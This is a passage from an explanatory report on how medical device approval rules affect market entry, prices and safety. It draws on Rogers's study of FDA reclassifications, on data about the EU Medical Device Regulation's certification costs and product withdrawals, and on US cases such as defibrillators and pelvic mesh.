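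| Skip every FDA-linked stage in the survey by Makower and colleagues | $75 million of $94 million | about 55% |

The first row seems closest to the truth for an implant such as a stent, because hospitals and insurers would demand a trial even without the rule. A maker might well skip the trial for a device whose performance buyers can judge for themselves, and the share due to the rule would then be larger.

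When the FDA moves a device from Class III to Class II, the maker saves only the difference in cost between the two routes. In the survey, FDA-linked spending was $51 million higher for PMA devices than for 510(k) devices, but the PMA devices were also riskier and would have needed more testing on any route. The FDA estimated that firms would save only $1.16 million per submission for the tuberculosis test. It counted the application, fees, annual reports and hosting inspections, and assumed no saving on trials. A maker's gain from reclassification therefore depends largely on whether the FDA stops asking for a clinical trial.

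## What happened when the FDA eased its requirements?

If approval costs keep firms out, more firms should enter a device type after the FDA moves it to a lower class, unless demand also falls because buyers relied on the stricter review. Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, tested this on the FDA's reclassifications between 1980 and 2015. In the latest version of the study (December 2025), Rogers finds that entry rose sharply after moves from Class III to Class II. The evidence is weaker on entry after moves from Class II to Class I, and on safety after either kind of move.

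### How Rogers measured the effect

The sample of moves from Class III to Class II has only 12 device types. They include contact lenses, digital mammography machines, spinal fusion implants, machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves, and a blood test for the drug tacrolimus. The FDA moved all of them on its own initiative. Rogers left out 17 other types that the FDA moved because a company or trade association had petitioned. Companies may petition when they have a product ready, and patent filings for those 17 types did jump in the year of the announcement.

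The second group has about 120 types, such as hospital beds, ventilator tubing and simple blood tests. In 1996 and 1998 the FDA stopped requiring a 510(k) review before these devices could be sold. Rogers treats this as a move from Class II to Class I, but the FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) describes the 1998 types as Class II devices that are exempt from the 510(k). Their makers must still follow other rules, including those on manufacturing quality.

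For each device type the FDA moved, Rogers measured how much an outcome changed afterward and subtracted the change over the same years in comparable types that the FDA had not moved. Suppose the number of newcomers a year rose from 0.07 to 0.55 in the eased types and by 0.06 in the others. The estimated effect would be 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42 newcomers a year. Subtracting removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as growth in health spending. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the FDA had done nothing.

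The results could depend on which device types the eased ones are compared with, so Rogers used three comparison sets. The preferred set matches each eased type with the two types that had the most similar record over the previous five years, on measures such as patents and submissions. Another set pairs types that treat similar conditions, such as daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III. Some of these pairs are less similar, such as spinal fusion implants and a polymer replacement for a wrist bone. The last set contains types that the FDA eased only after the study period and presumably saw as similar candidates.

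In the decade before a move, the eased device types and their matches followed similar paths. The timing of the moves also seems to have had little to do with new inventions. For example, the FDA moved vascular grafts because a 1997 law required it to settle the status of old Class III types.

### Entry after moves from Class III to Class II

The estimates below use the matched comparison types. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

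| Per device type per year | Before, III to II | Change, III to II | Before, II to I | Change, II to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firms submitting a device | 0.07 | +0.42* | no data | no data |
| Incumbents submitting their first device of the type | 0.28 | +1.38* | no data | no data |
| New devices submitted | 0.95 | +3.00* | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36* | 7.45 | +5.38* |
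| Incumbents filing their first patent in the type | 1.55 | +0.57 | 2.32 | +0.32 |
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62* | 16.46 | +10.35 |

Rogers reports the first row as a 600% increase in new entry, but the starting rate was very low. Before the move, a typical device type attracted a firm new to the FDA about once every 14 years, and afterwards about once every two years. That is about four extra newcomers a decade, with a plausible range of roughly two to six after allowing for statistical error. (Rogers's text rounds the starting rate to 0.1 a year, which would give six extra newcomers a decade.)

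Incumbent entry rose by about 490%, or about 14 extra incumbents per device type each decade. That was three for every extra newcomer. The free-entry model predicted a stronger response from newcomers, but their entry rose by only a slightly larger percentage and by far fewer firms. Most of the firms that a costly PMA had kept out of these markets were already selling other devices.

After the FDA eased its requirements, the number of entrants, including both newcomers and incumbents, rose from about 3.5 a decade to about 21. The fall in cost outweighed any demand lost because buyers trusted the devices less. Rogers counted only entrants, so the study cannot show how much the HHI fell, if at all.

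The extra newcomers amount to about five a year across the 12 types in the sample, and one busy type could account for a good part of that total. Spinal implants may be that type, since Rogers was able to sample 20 new makers of them. The finding still holds up fairly well. The estimate is between 0.42 and 0.45 extra newcomers per type each year with each of the three comparison sets, and it stays clearly positive when Rogers uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of the busiest types.

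Submissions of new devices jumped as soon as the rules changed, whereas patents rose gradually over the following years. Some of the early submissions were probably products that firms had already developed and held back, or had been selling in Europe. The slower rise in patents suggests new research. The estimated rise in patents is about twice as large when measured against the other two comparison sets as against the matched types. Patents filed after the move received two to three times as many citations from later patents, and investors valued them about twice as highly, judging by the rise in the owner's share price when the patent was granted.

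### Entry after moves from Class II to Class I

A maker that no longer needs a 510(k) leaves no record of entry at the FDA, so for the second group Rogers counted firms filing their first patent in a device type. The annual count rose by 5.38 from a base of 7.45, or 72%. This is a rough guide to who is in the market, because a firm with a patent on a hospital bed may never sell one, and a firm that copies an existing bed needs no patent.

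The 72% figure also depends on the method. When Rogers estimated the proportional change directly, the rise was about 26%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the other two comparison sets, that method shows a slight fall. The gap between the methods suggests that a few heavily patented types account for much of the average. In the first two years after the 1996 and 1998 exemptions, the rise was 13.7%, again too small to rule out chance.

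In 2015 the FDA exempted more than 200 additional Class II device types. Within two years, each had gained about five more new patenting firms a year, compared with about one after the earlier exemptions. Rogers argues that the 1996 and 1998 exemptions had a smaller effect because they also took away a defence against lawsuits, which offset part of the manufacturers' savings, while makers of most of the 2015 types had already lost that defence.

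### Which firms responded

Rogers measured a firm's experience as the total time it had spent waiting for FDA decisions on earlier devices. After the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, submissions of new devices rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50% among the most experienced. Experienced firms submit far more devices to start with, so the two groups' increases were much closer in number of devices than in percentage terms. The calculation leaves out firms with no earlier record, because a percentage rise from zero is undefined, but separate counts of new entry cover them.

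Among publicly traded companies, the smallest third by assets also increased their patenting the most after both kinds of move. A firm's size was unrelated to its experience with the FDA in these data, so the two patterns seem to be separate. Private companies do not publish their assets, so this comparison leaves out the smallest firms.

A new company name in the FDA's records may not represent an independent competitor, because a large company could set up a subsidiary to sell a risky product and protect itself from lawsuits. Rogers checked 20 new spinal-implant makers that filed 510(k)s after the FDA eased the rules in 2008. One was a subsidiary. The rest had been founded since 2000, half of them in 2011 or later, and larger firms bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years. The newcomers in this market were generally independent and most of them lasted, but they may not be typical,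 because spinal implants attract an unusual amount of invention.

### Variety and prices

To see whether products changed, Rogers sorted patents into topics by the words they contained. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patenting grew most in topics such as catheters and delivery systems, and polymers and coatings, which suggests less invasive procedures and materials that the body tolerates better. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, it grew most in topics about connectors and the arrangement of parts, which Rogers links to modular designs and lower costs. Patents describe what firms are inventing, so this is indirect evidence about the choice doctors have.

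No national source recorded what hospitals paid for devices before 2011. Rogers therefore used what employers' insurance plans paid for outpatient procedures involving each device between 1996 and 2013. After moves from Class II to Class I, these payments fell by what Rogers reports as 32%. The estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. The free-entry model predicts lower prices when more firms enter, but several features of the data call for caution:

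- Only 15 of the exempted types could be linked to a procedure, and some share a billing code, so they cover about 11 different services. Several are routine blood tests.
- The claims data begin just two years before the change, which leaves little time to check whether payments were already falling.
- The payment covers the whole service. A fall in what insurers pay laboratories for routine tests would look the same as a fall in the price of the device.

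The size of the fall in payments also depends on how devices are linked to procedures. Rogers linked them using a language model, GPT-5 mini. Three other language models rated its links as more accurate than those of professional medical coders, by margins of 5 to 37 percentage points. With the human coders' links, which cover 48 types, the fall is only about 13%. Payments probably fell, but the amount is uncertain.

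After moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no clear change in payments, even though entry rose far more than in lower-risk markets. This result is based on three procedures: spinal fusion, shock-wave treatment for kidney stones and the tacrolimus test. Rogers suggests that firms in the lower-risk markets compete on price because they sell near-identical products, whereas makers of more complex devices compete on quality.

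### Injuries and deaths

Hospitals, manufacturers and others report harm involving devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. For each device type, Rogers counted the reports of serious harm between 1992 and 2019. The table again uses the matched comparison types, and the asterisk means the same as before.

| Reports per device type per year | Before, III to II | Change, III to II | Before, II to I | Change, II to I |
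|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | 0.07 | −0.65 |
| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, estimated hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type, and deaths may have risen too. The increase in hospitalisations is almost the same size with all three comparison sets. In the main analysis it is statistically significant only with the matched types, but with an alternative method it is significant with all three. These estimates cast some doubt on Rogers's summary that severe events did not increase.

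These figures are counts of reports, and firms were submitting about four times as many new devices after the move. If doctors used the devices more often, reports would rise even if each device were as safe as before. Dividing reports by the number of procedures would separate greater use from greater risk, but only three device types are linked to procedures, which is too few to do this. Total harm may well have risen, but these figures don't show whether the risk to each patient did.

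The results for moves from Class II to Class I look much better, with fewer reports of all three kinds. But a fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year is impossible for a device type that had only 0.14. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out this kind of mismatch when he discussed an earlier draft at the Federal Trade Commission's *Sixteenth Annual Microeconomics Conference* (2023). In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, he suspected that the cause was a change in the MAUDE database. It took in reports from hospitals from 1991 and from distributors and volunteers from 1993, but did not add manufacturers' reports until 1996, just as the FDA was exempting these types.

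Reports therefore rose for almost every kind of device, but more slowly for the exempted ones. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. By that estimate, the exempted types would have had 2.5 to 2.9 hospitalisation reports a year without the change. They actually had about one, which was still several times more than before. Fiedler's concern was that the two groups' similar trends when the database held few reports are weak evidence that they would have stayed similar once it held many.

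Rogers has since answered part of this criticism. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison types, and these did not jump in 1996. For the 15 exempted types linked to procedures, the drop is at least as large after dividing by the number of procedures. Recalls also fell, but not until about the seventh year. Rogers also points out that reports did not change after the 2015 exemptions, which suggests that makers do not stop reporting once they are exempt. That is a fair reply to the concern about reporting habits, but it does not settle Fiedler's, because MAUDE had no comparable change in coverage in 2015.

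MAUDE is also incomplete. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes a second reporting system, covering about 100 product categories, that the FDA kept from the public between 1999 and 2019. If Rogers's device types include any of these categories, they would look safer in the public records than they were.

The government has rejected a plan that relied on such counts. In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, proposed to exempt 83 Class II device types, including a ventilator for home use, because MAUDE held few or no reports of harm from them. Three months later the department and the FDA withdrew the plan. According to JD Supra, they objected that many events go unreported, that nobody verifies whether the device caused the harm, and that the database does not record how often people use each device.

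### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the apparent gains in safety mainly to exempted makers having more to fear from lawsuits. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal law can override state law. In the early 1990s many courts used it to dismiss injury claims over devices that the FDA had reviewed, including those with a 510(k). A maker that no longer needed a 510(k) lost this defence and so had a stronger reason to prevent injuries.

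A firm's incentive to make its designs safer depends on how much it has to lose. Suppose a design change would halve a 2% chance of a $100 million judgment. A company with $500 million in assets would save $1 million on average. A company with $5 million in assets would go bankrupt after losing that much, so the same change would save it only $50,000 on average. If the change costs $300,000, only the large firm will make it.

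Rogers found that after the exemptions, the largest firms were more than 150% more likely to file at least one patent that mentioned safety. Small firms responded less, and serious events involving their devices fell less. After the 2015 exemptions, which left most makers as exposed to lawsuits as before, neither serious events nor recalls changed.

The dates fit the explanation less well. In 1996, the Supreme Court greatly weakened the defence for all Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. In slides for the 2023 conference, Rogers wrote that courts protected both Class II and Class III devices before 1996 and only Class III afterwards. If so, makers exempted in 1998 had already lost most of their protection, as had makers that still needed a 510(k). Any safety gains from liability in these years may have come more from the Court's ruling than from the exemptions.

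The 2015 result also has two possible explanations. Safety may have stayed the same because liability did not change, as Rogers argues. Or the earlier improvement may have come largely from the changes in MAUDE, so a cleaner test shows no effect. Under either explanation, the result supports the more modest claim that exempting low-risk devices did no detectable harm.

Other studies give better evidence that liability affects what device makers do. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a mass lawsuit, which took seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the affected product category. Submissions recovered soon after the case ended, and devices introduced during or after the litigation were less often involved in deaths and injuries. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) studied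 a reduction in liability. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that PMA approval blocks many injury claims, approvals rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones.

So lawsuits seem to make devices safer, but they can also drive out products and suppliers. In an earlier study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo found that innovation in implants fell sharply after the companies that supplied polymers for them became much more exposed to lawsuits, because large suppliers withdrew from a market that earned them little.

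Liability is also least effective for the small firms that easier approval attracts. Rogers proposes requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would set safety conditions and charge more for dangerous products. The premium would also be a compliance cost, but unlike the cost of a clinical trial, it would probably vary with a firm's sales and safety record.

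### When is a device type old enough?

Rogers also asked whether easing is safer for older technologies, whose ways of failing are better understood. Rogers measured each device type's age from its first known study, patent or FDA submission to the year of the move. For each type, Rogers estimated how the move changed the share of adverse-event reports that were serious, then fitted a line relating that change to age. Using a share avoids some problems with raw counts, since heavier use should increase minor and serious reports alike.

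After a move from Class III to Class II, the predicted share of serious events falls only for device types older than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old and a quarter of Class II types are over 63, so Rogers sees many candidates for easing.

The age thresholds are imprecise. The first, about 30 years, comes from 25 device types, including some that companies had petitioned the FDA to ease. Each extra year of age lowers the estimated effect on the serious share by about 0.5 percentage points, but the statistical range is about 0.1 to 0.9, so the true threshold could be many years from 30. For moves from Class II to Class I, the effect falls by only about 0.03 points a year, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Easing also adds the most patents when a device type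 is young, which is when the estimates predict the greatest danger.

Age is also an unreliable guide for types whose rules the FDA has chosen not to ease. The FDA moved the 12 types because it judged lighter rules would control their risks. Three of the 12 are implants, and none keeps a patient alive. Pacemakers are well over 30 years old, but the study has no evidence on what would happen if a firm could sell one after a cheaper review. For this reason, Fiedler thought the Class III results would probably not generalise. He was less worried about the exempted Class II types, because the effects looked similar for types with different records of harm, but he asked why the FDA had put them in a different class from their matches. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply only to the lower-risk types within each class.

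Fiedler also questioned Rogers's estimate of the gain to society. Rogers values the benefit of moving a device type from Class II to Class I at about $53 million a year, with nearly $49 million coming from extra patents and the rest from deaths avoided. To get the patent figure, Rogers counted a fifth of the patents' value to their owners as a gain to society, assuming the rest came at competitors' expense. Fiedler asked whether a fifth was right and how the estimate accounted for research costs. The 2025 version still uses a fifth and lists no deduction for research costs.

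For moves from Class III to Class II, the same method gives a gain of $32 million a year from patents, less about $11 million for extra deaths. The estimate for deaths ranges from a $3 million gain to a $24 million loss, so the balance is positive only if the patents are worth roughly what Rogers assumes. Despite these doubts, Fiedler considered it an important lesson that classification decisions, especially between Class III and Class II, can greatly affect patenting and entry.

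## What happened when requirements were raised?

While the FDA was easing its requirements for some device types, the European Union raised its own for almost all types. The MDR, adopted in 2017, covers devices already on sale as well as new ones, so it tests the prediction that makers who must recertify devices will withdraw the products that sell least. The test is messy because the Covid-19 pandemic occurred during it and nobody had counted the devices on the European market beforehand.

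### What the MDR added

The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces the law to a series of scandals. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material its notified body had approved. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also harmed patients. The Commission blamed insufficient clinical data and weak supervision of notified bodies, among other things.

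The MDR requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers and makes postmarket surveillance a legal duty. Manufacturers must renew certificates at least every five years. Some devices moved to a higher class and needed a notified body for the first time. The notified bodies also had to qualify again, which took 1,041 days on average, so few were available when nearly every manufacturer needed one. By October 2025 there were 51, and manufacturers no longer regarded their number as a main problem.

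The EU first postponed the law's start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old rules, known as legacy devices, could stay on sale during a transition period due to end in May 2024. By mid-2022 that date looked unworkable. MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, reported in *Analysing the availability of medical devices in 2022* (2022) that more than 85% of over 500,000 previously certified devices still had no MDR certificate. Getting one took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before.

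In March 2023 the EU moved the deadlines to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones, on several conditions. The European Commission (2025) later called the extensions a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place. They also make the evidence harder to interpret, since a maker of a marginal product can keep selling it for now and decide later whether to withdraw it.

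### Certificates and waiting times

The best official figures come from surveys that every notified body answered for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The last row of the table comes from a companion report, the institute's survey of device makers (July 2026).

| Total by end of October | MDR applications filed | MDR certificates issued |
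|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The gap between the columns does not show how many applications are pending, because one application can lead to several certificates and many only ask for a change to an existing certificate. Such changes accounted for 59% of applications among the manufacturers in the July 2026 survey.

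In June 2025, about 8,400 of roughly 15,000 MDR certificates were first-time ones, and the rest were later versions. The first-time certificates equalled about a third of the 25,034 certificates that notified bodies had in force under the old rules in April 2022. The shortfall is not a count of lost devices, because one new certificate may replace several old ones.

Notified bodies rarely refuse applications. The institute's March 2026 report gives two totals for refused applications, 817 and 1,115, both under 4% of the applications filed. The Commission gives reasons for 1,149 refusals, and 55% of those applications fell outside the kinds of device the notified body could certify. If the MDR is removing products, it is doing so mainly through cost and delay.

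Makers and notified bodies disagree about how long certification takes. Among notified bodies, 53% said a maker that needs certificates for both its quality system and its product usually gets them 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. Of the makers who gave a figure, 54% said it took 19 months or more. Before signing, most makers spend at least six months preparing the application and then typically wait two or three months for the contract. Adding the median answer for each stage gives a total of roughly 27 to 39 months.

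Manufacturers cause part of the delay in certification. The Commission attributes certification time almost equally to manufacturers and notified bodies, and about half of the notified bodies said that more than three quarters of the clinical evaluation reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate.

### What certification costs

The two official sources give similar figures for notified bodies' fees but very different figures for the total cost of certification. The Commission's figures are averages for manufacturers' most recent certificates, while the institute's are for initial certificates.

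| Cost per certificate (€) | Commission, average | July 2026 survey, average | July 2026 survey, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system, total | 882,988 | 88,867 | 50,000 |
| Quality system, notified body fees | 48,968 | 56,872 | 32,500 |
| Product, total | 385,617 | 194,785 | 100,000 |
| Product, notified body fees | 68,309 | 83,782 | 50,000 |

Firms can read fees off an invoice, but they have to decide for themselves how much staff time and testing to count as compliance. The Commission understood its totals to cover the full burden, including clinical data and staff. The institute asked for direct costs and excluded quality-system answers above €1 million, and three quarters of its respondents had fewer than 250 employees. The lower figures are probably closer to the true cost for a typical small firm. Neither source includes the cost of new clinical trials, which the Commission could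 not obtain.

Trade association figures also suggest that costs rose, but they don't establish by how much. MedTech Europe (2025) reported that certification and maintenance costs rose by up to 100% or more compared with the old rules.

Large firms paid 165% more than small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality-system certificate. The Commission could not say whether this was because of their size or because they make riskier devices, and it had no figures for cost relative to sales. Small firms almost certainly still spend a larger share of their sales. If a company with €10 million in annual sales pays €100,000, it spends 1% of its sales, while a company with €500 million in annual sales that pays 165% more spends about 0.05%.

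These sums are a small fraction of the $75 million in FDA-linked spending that US makers reported for a PMA device, but they are a burden because they recur and apply to each product separately. At the July 2026 medians, a certificate costs €100,000 and its upkeep €30,000 a year. With the certificate spread over five years, the total is €50,000 a year, or about €85,000 at the averages. Suppose a surgical instrument needs its own product certificate and sells 300 units a year in Europe at €100 above unit cost. It earns €30,000 a year, less than the €50,000 cost, so its maker should drop it, although it was profitable under the old rules.

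### Which devices makers withdrew

In the July 2026 survey, 73 of 152 device makers (48%) had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. Of those 73, 46 said that revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval and 37 mentioned low sales. Ordinary turnover also played a part, as 16 were replacing products with newer ones and 14 had products at the end of their life. One maker thought the clinical studies required for absorbable bone screws and plates were out of proportion to the revenue. Another had sold small volumes in Europe and left to concentrate on the United States.

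In 2022, more than half of the firms MedTech Europe surveyed were planning cuts, and those firms expected to discontinue a third of their devices. The later figure of 48% suggests that many made at least some of these cuts, but the institute did not ask what share of their devices they had withdrawn. The worst fears were about orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients. According to the Commission, 29% of makers in a 2024 industry survey planned to move none of their orphan devices to the MDR. In the July 2026 survey, only five of the 73 makers that had withdrawn any product said they had withdrawn an orphan or niche one.

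The makers in that survey held MDR certificates covering 49,671 devices, of which only 6% were new to the European market and 16 counted as novel. Law (2025) reported in *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance* that the share choosing the EU for a first launch had fallen by 33% among large device makers and by 19% among smaller ones. Makers used to launch in Europe years before the United States, so this is a reversal if the survey is representative. However, the European device market kept growing by about 6% a year, and patents granted in the sector rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024.

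The Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate how far the regulations alone had affected availability.

### Why large firms report more cuts than small ones

The consultancy EY surveyed 470 companies and other stakeholders for the Commission in 2023 and 2024. According to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), 69% of large companies said they had cut their product range in response to the new rules, compared with 13% of small and medium-sized ones. This seems to be the opposite of what a fixed cost should do, which is affect smaller companies more.

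Most of the puzzle may be arithmetic. A firm reports a cut if it drops even one product, and large firms have more products to drop. Suppose every product in Europe has the same 5% chance of withdrawal, independent of the others. A firm with n products then reports a cut with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The probability is 14% with three products and 69% with 23. The two groups could therefore face the same risk per product and still give the answers EY received. If the small firms in the survey had only one product each, their 13% would mean a risk per product more than twice that of a large firm with 23 products.

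A firm with one product also has no range to cut, so it can only stay in the industry or leave, and firms that have left are unlikely to answer a survey. If new rules caused 20 of 100 small firms to close and 10 of the remaining 80 to drop a product, a survey of the survivors would find that 12.5% had made cuts, although the rules had affected 30% of the original group. RAPS reports that some respondents had stopped production entirely, but it gives the share as 17% in one place and 24% in another, and doesn't break it down by firm size.

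Timing probably adds to the difference. Larger companies were already filing applications in 2022, so they had to decide early which products to keep. Smaller ones could put off the decision when the deadlines moved.

In the EY survey, 57% of all respondents had cut their range. If that figure covers the same respondents as the 69% for large firms and the 13% for smaller ones, about 79% of them were large. But 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 device manufacturers are small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025). Weighting the two groups by their actual shares of manufacturers lowers the overall figure from 57% to about 19%.

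The July 2026 survey gives a partial check, since only 36 of its 152 device makers were large. Even if all 36 had withdrawn something, 37 of the 116 smaller firms, or 32%, must have done so too. That share is well above EY's 13%, but it includes withdrawals for any reason. Counting only the makers that blamed reapproval costs lowers the minimum to 10 of 116, or 9%, which is consistent with EY's figure. The evidence that small firms have mostly kept their product ranges intact is therefore weak, and there is none that large firms suffered more per product.

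### What industry surveys and official data can show

Trade associations, whose members want lighter rules, produced much of the early evidence. Their surveys also reach different mixes of firms. The 138 device makers that responded to MedTech Europe (2025) were split almost evenly between large and small and held 35–40% of the European market, so their answers are a fair guide to sales but a poor guide to the typical company. The German association BVMed (2025) published a survey in October 2025 of 245 participants, 209 of them based in Germany. About 63% had fewer than 250 employees and 24% had more than 750. That is closer to the industry's actual mix of firm sizes, but large firms are still overrepresented and the survey mostly reflects one country.

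The institute's survey of device makers is independent of the industry, but trade associations helped to distribute it, and nobody knows how many firms received it. Participation fell from 501 device makers in the first round to 152 in the third, and those 152 hold only about 4% of all MDR certificates. The Commission warned of a similar bias in its own public consultation, where people with negative views may have been more eager to reply.

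Every notified body answered, so their data have no gap from non-response. But the data cover only firms that approached a notified body, so they miss any company that gave up before applying. They also count certificates, which do not correspond to devices or to firms. Since January 2025, makers have had to warn the authorities before an interruption in supply that could cause serious harm. The first 40 or so notices included about a dozen for devices with no alternative. These notices are the most direct evidence on the loss of essential devices, and they suggest that few have been lost so far, unless firms are failing to report.

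Surveys are best for learning why firms drop products, and official counts are best for tracking the pace of certification. Neither gives the number of firms that left the market or a measure of concentration such as the HHI. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, should eventually make it possible to count those firms. The Commission scheduled device registration to become compulsory in May 2026, but the database will have no reliable baseline from before the MDR.

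### The proposed reform

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would keep the structure of the MDR but cut its running costs. Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed period, and notified bodies would instead review them periodically. Makers could rely more on data from equivalent devices and on computer models. Implants in Class IIa, the lower of the EU's two medium-risk classes, would no longer require a clinical investigation. A European Commission newsletter also lists a faster route for breakthrough devices and a 50% cut in notified body fees for orphan devices.

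Halving the fees would lower the total cost of a product certificate by only a little under a quarter, since fees make up between 43% and 50% of that cost in the July 2026 survey. Ending fixed renewals should matter more for products that barely cover their costs, because their makers would no longer face a large bill every five years. MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports ending fixed renewals.

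The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text, so the 2027 and 2028 deadlines stand for now. The EESC (2026), an advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed the proposal on 29 April 2026 by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. Irish Legal News' *Digital Health* (2026) describes a May 2026 implementing regulation, made under the Commission's existing powers, that should make certification easier to schedule and budget for.

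### Three American cases

The FDA has also required makers of existing products to go through PMA. Counting the firms before and after is difficult because FDA files record clearances and approvals, and a cleared device may have been off the market for years. None of the three best-known cases has a reliable count of active sellers before the change. In two of them, lawsuits coincided with the new requirement.

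**Automated external defibrillators**, the portable machines in airports and offices that shock a heart in cardiac arrest back into rhythm, were long sold with a 510(k) even though they were Class III devices. When the FDA ordered PMAs in early 2015, it cited about 72,000 reports of failures since 2005 and 111 recalls covering more than two million machines. It pointed to design and manufacturing faults, such as poor control of purchased components.

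Six established brands later won approval: Philips, Physio-Control, Zoll, Cardiac Science, Defibtech and HeartSine. A start-up, Avive, followed in 2022. By 2019, mergers had reduced the six brands to four owners, with Stryker and Zoll holding two each. Of the three cases, this one best shows the effect of raising requirements, because mass litigation was not a factor. The main makers stayed in the market. The doubts about these machines concerned reliability, and a firm with a reliable product could address them without proving again that defibrillation saves lives.

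Silicone breast implants were on sale before the 1976 device law, so makers had never had to prove them safe. In April 1991 the FDA called for premarket approval applications (PMAs). In January 1992 it asked makers to stop selling the implants, and in April it found that none of the applications contained enough data. After that, women could receive silicone implants only in clinical studies, mostly for reconstruction. General sale resumed in November 2006 with two approved makers, Mentor and Allergan, and the FDA approved a third, Sientra, in 2012.

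Approval cost alone cannot explain the fall. Dow Corning, the best-known maker, left the business in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of injury claims, after it and other companies had agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no good evidence that the implants caused diseases of the whole body, but it found frequent local problems such as rupture and hardening. The FDA had rejected the applications because they lacked data that makers had gone decades without collecting. The approval requirement, the lawsuits and the missing data all contributed to the fall within the same few months, and there were too few firms to estimate how much each one mattered.

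**Mesh for pelvic organ prolapse.** Surgeons placed this mesh through the vagina to support organs that had slipped. Makers reached the market with 510(k)s, often using meshes for other operations as predicates. After reports of pain and of mesh wearing through tissue, the FDA warned in 2011 that serious complications were not rare. In January 2012 it ordered more than 30 makers of urogynaecological mesh, including some makers of incontinence slings, to run postmarket studies. Most makers of prolapse mesh stopped selling it rather than run the studies. The FDA moved the product to Class III in January 2016 and required PMAs by July 2018. Only Boston Scientific and Coloplast were still selling it in April 2019, when the agency ordered them to stop because they had not shown it was safe and effective.

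Most makers left before the FDA demanded a PMA, so they could at most have been anticipating its cost. The study orders also imposed compliance costs, but they coincided with claims from tens of thousands of women, which gave makers reason to leave whatever the studies cost. The last two firms did pay for applications, which failed on the evidence. The market went from many makers to none because makers could not show that the product's benefits justified its risks, not because a fixed cost drove out viable competitors.

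### Why raising a requirement does not mirror easing one

A newcomer has to pay for both development and approval, while an incumbent has only the new approval cost left to pay. That should make incumbents hard to displace, but they also have less time left to recover that cost.

The hypothetical market from the free-entry model shows both effects. After seven firms have each paid $31 million, the government raises the total cost to $94 million per firm, so a firm that must be certified again has to pay another $63 million.

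| When the stricter rule arrives | Firms that remain or enter |
|---|---|
| Before anyone enters | 4 |
| Just after seven firms enter, for new devices only | 7 |
| Just after seven firms enter, for all devices | 5 |
| Halfway through the product's life, for all devices | 3 |

In the last row, the market size, M, has halved to $1,200 million. A fourth firm would earn only $48 million in the time left, too little to cover the $63 million. Depending on when it takes effect, the same rule can therefore leave more or fewer firms in the market than if it had applied from the start.

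Repeal would not undo the damage either. If the government restored the old rule straight after the last case, newcomers would again need $31 million, and the market would have room for five firms. Without the temporary rule, all seven would have stayed because they had already spent their money. The loss would be smaller if the government corrected the mistake quickly, because firms that still had their designs and staff could return for less than $31 million. Easing the MDR now should therefore save products that makers have yet to recertify, but do much less to bring back those they have already dropped.

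For the same reason, Rogers's estimate of how many firms enter after requirements are eased cannot be reversed to forecast how many leave after they are tightened. Firms also tend to leave around a deadline, when they must either pay to comply or stop selling. In October 2025, 38% of makers in the institute's survey had certified a tenth or less of the product range they meant to keep. They have until December 2027 to decide on high-risk devices and until December 2028 to decide on the rest.

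## Does stricter review before sale make devices better or safer?

Stricter review delays products and raises their makers' costs, so it is worthwhile only if patients benefit enough. The most careful estimate of that benefit is for coronary stents, which faced lighter rules in Europe than in the United States. Recall records cover far more devices but provide less evidence about the effects of review.

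### Stents in Europe and the United States

The final version of Grennan and Town's study, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, covers 372 US hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK from 2004 to 2013.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale, average | 11 | 39 |
| Makers, average | 4 | 21 |
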